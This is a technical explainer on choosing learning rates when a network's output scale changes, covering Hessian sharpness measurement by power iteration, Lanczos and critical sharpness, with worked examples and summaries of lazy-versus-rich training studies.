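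Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, studied models that keep their weights and activations at a fixed length. The original version, nGPT, has settings that scale with its size, but its best learning rate still changed with width. Shigida and colleagues found that weight updates aligned only partly with their inputs, so the changes added up to less than ηn. When they multiplied the learning rate of the hidden layers by n^(−3/4), a 2.8-fold cut for a fourfold increase in width, the best rate transferred almost perfectly. They compared final losses and did not measure sharpness, so their result concerns the best learning rate and is only weak evidence about the stability limit. It does show that the exponent for Adam depends on the architecture, because the exponent depends on how well updates and inputs align.

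## How should the learning rate be set when the output scale is changed?

When the output scale α increases, dividing the learning rate by α² is usually safe. When α decreases, no formula is reliable enough to replace a search over learning rates. In both cases, the starting point is the sharpness of the centred network at its original scale.

### Centring in practice

Centring requires a second forward pass through the frozen initial network at every step. If the training set is fixed, storing the initial outputs avoids this pass.

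Setting the last layer's initial weights to zero also makes the output start at zero, but Atanasov and colleagues warn against this. The output's gradient with respect to every earlier layer is then zero, so a lazy network trains only its last layer. Zeroing the last layer also changes the learning-rate limit. In the two-weight network θ₁θ₂, for example, the Gauss-Newton term has an eigenvalue of 2α² when the weights start at (1, 1) and α² when they start at (1, 0).

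Large output scales cause rounding errors. Atanasov and colleagues needed 64-bit numbers for α above about 1,000, because each update was around a millionth or less and the centred output was a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. But an α of 100 to 1,000 already made training lazy in nearly all their tasks, so there is little reason to go higher.

*Lazy vs hasty* describes a different problem, caused by batch normalisation. During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current mini-batch, and a large α magnifies small changes in these statistics. Holding them fixed or leaving out batch normalisation avoids the problem.

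### Measuring the sharpness

The standard method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H. LeCun and colleagues used it in 1992 with approximate products, but the products are now exact. If v is the current unit vector, Hv is the gradient of the scalar ∇L·v with v held constant. Each round also records v·Hv, the curvature along v, and the iteration stops when this value settles.

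Power iteration on the Hessian [10.5 9.5; 9.5 10.5], starting from (1, 0), gives Rayleigh quotients of 10.5, 19.95 and 19.9999, which approach the largest eigenvalue, 20.

According to *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which presents a software package for this purpose, computing one product Hv takes as much work as computing one gradient. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) puts it at two backpropagation passes. Twenty rounds therefore take roughly as much work as 20 to 40 gradient evaluations on the same data. In *Hessian Surgery*, one product for a network with 23 million parameters took about five seconds on a laptop-class processor, using 128 images.

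The estimate converges quickly when the top eigenvalue is much larger than the next one, because each round multiplies the remaining error by the square of the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first. With eigenvalues of 20 and 19, cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 45 rounds. The recorded curvature never exceeds the true sharpness, so stopping early gives a learning-rate limit that is too high.

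Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in size, which may be negative. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) describes this as rare, but it matters at small output scales. At α = 0.01, the centred two-weight network starts with eigenvalues of 0.01 and −0.0098. Power iteration started at (1, 0) still gives an estimate 23 percent too low after 50 rounds. Replacing Hv with Hv + 0.01v adds 0.01 to both eigenvalues, and a single round then gives the right answer after the 0.01 is subtracted. Atanasov and colleagues found their sharpness measurements unreliable early in training at small α, possibly in part because the largest positive and negative eigenvalues were nearly equal in size.

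The Lanczos algorithm needs fewer products because it uses all the earlier vectors instead of only the latest. It starts from a random unit vector q₁. At step j it computes Hq_j, records a_j = q_j·Hq_j, and subtracts from Hq_j its components along q_j and q_{j−1}. The remainder has length b_j, and dividing the remainder by b_j gives q_{j+1}. The a_j go on the diagonal of a small matrix and the b_j go next to the diagonal. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix approximates the sharpness.

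In exact arithmetic, the vectors q_j are all perpendicular. On a computer, rounding errors make them lose this property and the method can fail, so *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) recommends making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones again. Most users can rely on a library. For example, *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) passes Hessian-vector products to SciPy's `eigsh` function with the option `which='LA'`, which returns the largest eigenvalue rather than the one with the largest absolute value.

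Every round must use the same examples, or the method mixes different matrices. Using the whole training set is ideal but slow. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019), 90 Lanczos steps for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet took about 20 hours. Atanasov and colleagues used one fixed batch of 512 examples. A batch tends to overestimate the sharpness, because the largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices cannot exceed the average of their largest eigenvalues. For full-batch training, this error is safe because it makes the estimated largest stable learning rate too low rather than too high.

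### When a cheaper measurement will do

The tangent kernel can replace the Hessian if the loss is squared error, the network is centred and α is large. In the two-weight network at α = 10, it gives an estimated sharpness of 200 before training, compared with a true value of 190.

The kernel is practical only for small problems. With 500 examples and ten outputs, storing the 5,000 gradients of a model with 23 million parameters takes about 460 gigabytes. For larger problems, power iteration can be applied directly to the Gauss-Newton term. Each round multiplies v by the matrix of the model's first derivatives, then by the second derivatives of the loss, and then by the transposed matrix of first derivatives. Under squared error and cross-entropy, this term has no negative eigenvalues, so the sign problem does not arise.

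Very large models need another approach. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that fast attention code often lacks second derivatives and that iterative solvers can take hundreds of rounds. They instead find the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest at which the next update would raise the loss. Starting from a guess, they double or halve the rate until one rate lowers the loss and another raises it, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. This takes five or six forward passes. They call 2/η_c the critical sharpness and use it to show progressive sharpening in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

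The critical sharpness measures curvature along the update, so it can miss a steep direction if the update barely moves along it. In the valley with eigenvalues 20 and 1, if the error is 1 in the shallow direction and 0.001 in the steep one, the critical learning rate η_c is about 2, although the stability limit is 0.1. In full-batch experiments by Kalra and colleagues, the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early on and then jumped to 2/η, while the true sharpness rose steadily. The critical sharpness is a good way to check whether a run has reached the edge of stability, but a poor way to choose its first learning rate.

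### Choosing the learning rate

The sharpness should be measured before training or during a run with a very low learning rate, because at the edge of stability the measured value is just 2/η, where η is the learning rate that run used.

At the original scale, a sensible starting learning rate is 1/λ_max, which is half the limit. For larger α, holding ηα² fixed keeps the same safety margin. For smaller α, the range to search lies between the rates given by the inverse-square rule and the depth-corrected rule, in which the limit grows as α^(−2/L) for L layers.

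Suppose a three-layer network has a sharpness of 40 at α = 1, so its limit is 0.05. The table compares the two rules with the exact limit for a centred chain of three equal weights, whose loss carries a constant factor that makes the sharpness at its α = 1 solution 40:

| α | Inverse-square rule | Depth-corrected rule | Chain of three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | does not apply | 0.0011 |
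| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

At α = 10, the rule's limit is too low by a factor of about two, which is harmless. At α = 0.1, the two rules' limits differ by a factor of more than 20. The chain's initial sharpness implies a limit of 3.8, which doesn't show which rule is right.

A real network's limit could be near either end of this range, because the scale at which the inverse-square rule stops working depends on the normalisation. For example, a wide network that divides its output by the square root of its width may still roughly follow the rule at α = 0.1.

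It is therefore best to start with the highest rate and divide by about √10 each time, trying 5, 1.6, 0.5, 0.16 and 0.05. In the chain, gradient descent diverges at 5 and 1.6 and converges at 0.5 with a slowly fading oscillation. When Atanasov and colleagues compared loss curves across scales, they used the second-highest rate that converged, which here would be 0.16.

Each trial must last long enough to leave the initial plateau, because the sharpness rises mostly after that. The search must also use the final run's batch size. When Atanasov and colleagues reduced the batch size from 256 to 16, the highest workable learning rate fell at small α but hardly changed in the lazy regime. A short warmup followed by a gradual decay of the learning rate did not affect how the highest workable rate scaled with α.

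With Adam, the corresponding rule for large α is to divide the learning rate by α instead of α². Atanasov and colleagues calculate this for a simple model, and their appendix gives the rule some experimental support with learning-rate maps for a convolutional network trained with Adam.

### Tracking the sharpness during the run

Later measurements take little compute because the eigenvectors change slowly. Power iteration started from the previous eigenvector usually takes one to three rounds, according to *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*.

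The most convenient quantity to plot is ηλ_max/2, which reaches 1 at the threshold for plain gradient descent. Momentum and Adam have different thresholds. Kalra and colleagues show that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, lowers the threshold for λ_max from 2/η to 2/η minus the decay coefficient. The threshold also changes if η changes during the run. In Kalra and colleagues' transformers, the rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed near the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the learning rate decayed.

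### What a wrong learning rate looks like

Immediate overflow usually means that someone raised α without lowering η. In the example, keeping η at 0.05 when α = 10 gives ηλ_max = 200, so the error in the steepest direction grows 199-fold per step. A loss that starts near 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number in about nine steps. At small α, divergence can come much later, when the network leaves the plateau and its sharpness rises. With cross-entropy, the loss may become high and erratic without overflowing.

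If the loss spikes in the first few steps and then recovers, the run has probably catapulted. Measuring the sharpness before and after the spike shows whether it has, because a catapult leaves the sharpness well below its starting value. The run may still reach a good solution, but it is no longer a clean example of lazy training, since its tangent kernel has changed. An experiment on lazy training should repeat the run at a lower learning rate.

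When α is small, a loss that stays flat for a long time often just means that training is slow. At α = 0.001, the three-weight chain stays on its plateau for about 3,800 steps if η is left at 0.05, but for only about 40 steps at η = 5, which is still stable. Doubling the learning rate is a good test, because it should roughly halve the length of the plateau if training is only slow. If the loss stays flat and the gradient is exactly zero, the network may be dead, for example because all its rectified linear units output zero.

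Sharpness that stays at 2/η is fine if the loss is still falling over time. But comparing sharpness across output scales is then pointless, because each value only reflects that run's learning rate. Temporarily cutting η, as Cohen and colleagues did, shows whether the threshold is limiting the sharpness.

### Comparing runs with different output scales

The amount of training in a given number of steps depends on the learning rate η and the output scale α. In a lazy run, each step changes the predictions in proportion to ηα², so runs should be compared at equal ηα²t, where t is the number of steps. Early in a rich run, the predictions are still nearly constant and the weights move at a speed proportional to ηα, so runs should be compared at equal ηαt.

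For example, the depth-corrected rule limits the three-layer network's learning rate to 1.1 at α = 0.01 and 5 at α = 0.001. At these rates, the run with α = 0.001 needs about 2.2 times as many steps as the run with α = 0.01 to reach the same ηαt. Once a run leaves the plateau, neither quantity works well for comparing runs, and it is safer to compare them at equal training loss.

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained two-layer networks to judge whether two inputs are the same. They varied γ, the inverse of the output scale, between 0 and 1 and set the learning rate to γ² times a constant. In their normalisation, this range is on the lazy side, where the inverse-square rule is appropriate. Networks with larger γ learned the task from far fewer distinct training symbols. With a fixed learning rate, the network at γ = 0.1 would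 have changed its predictions a hundred times as fast as the one at γ = 1, and any resulting instability could have been mistaken for an effect of lazy training.

*Lazy vs hasty* tested whether lazy and ordinary networks learn easy and difficult examples in a different order. It trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with a learning rate of 0.01 at α = 1 and 0.000001 at α = 100. It compared the networks at equal training loss because the scaled one needed 1,000 passes through the data to converge, while the ordinary one trained for 200. The ordinary network favoured easy examples more strongly, and when 15 percent of the labels were random, it delayed learning the mislabelled examples.

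The control runs are good evidence that the output scale, not the smaller learning rate, caused that difference in the order of learning. Unscaled runs at different learning rates all followed the same path when compared at equal loss on the correctly labelled images, at least early in training.

The learning rate matters even more in experiments on grokking, where the result is itself a length of time. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* used centred networks with η = η₀/α² and found that a larger α lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the rule. Fitting the data lazily takes about 1/(ηα²) steps, and changing the features takes about 1/(ηα). Raising α from 1 to 10 then has these effects:

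| Rule for η | Steps to fit the training data | Steps to change the features |
|---|---|---|
| η₀/α² | unchanged | 10 times as many |
| fixed | a hundredth as many | a tenth as many |

The network generalises later under the first rule and sooner under the second, which may explain why Singh and colleagues found opposite effects of the output scale under the two rules. The calculation ignores the fall in the training error, which further slows the change in features.

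Weight decay is another possible confounder in these experiments. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, raising the decay coefficient from 1 to 5 removed the delay at α = 0.5, and raising α to 1.4 restored it. The optimiser was AdamW, which shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to η times the decay coefficient. Lowering η as α rises therefore also weakens the decay per step, unless the experimenter raises the coefficient to compensate.

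Geiger and colleagues varied α over 11 orders of magnitude, so under the inverse-square rule the learning rate would have had to span 22 orders of magnitude. Instead of choosing a learning rate, they divided the loss by α² and approximated gradient flow with steps of adjustable length. Each step had to change every scaled training prediction by less than 0.1, and the gradient had to stay almost the same from one step to the next. Making the gradient condition 100 times stricter changed the outputs by less than 0.1 percent and roughly doubled the running time.

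With this set-up, the loss curves of lazy networks coincided for every α. In rich networks, the time to halve the loss was proportional to α√h, where h is the width. Their time already includes the factor α², so rich networks of a given width halve the loss at the same ηαt. Their method separates the effect of the output scale from that of the learning rate, but it does not show which constant learning rates would have worked.
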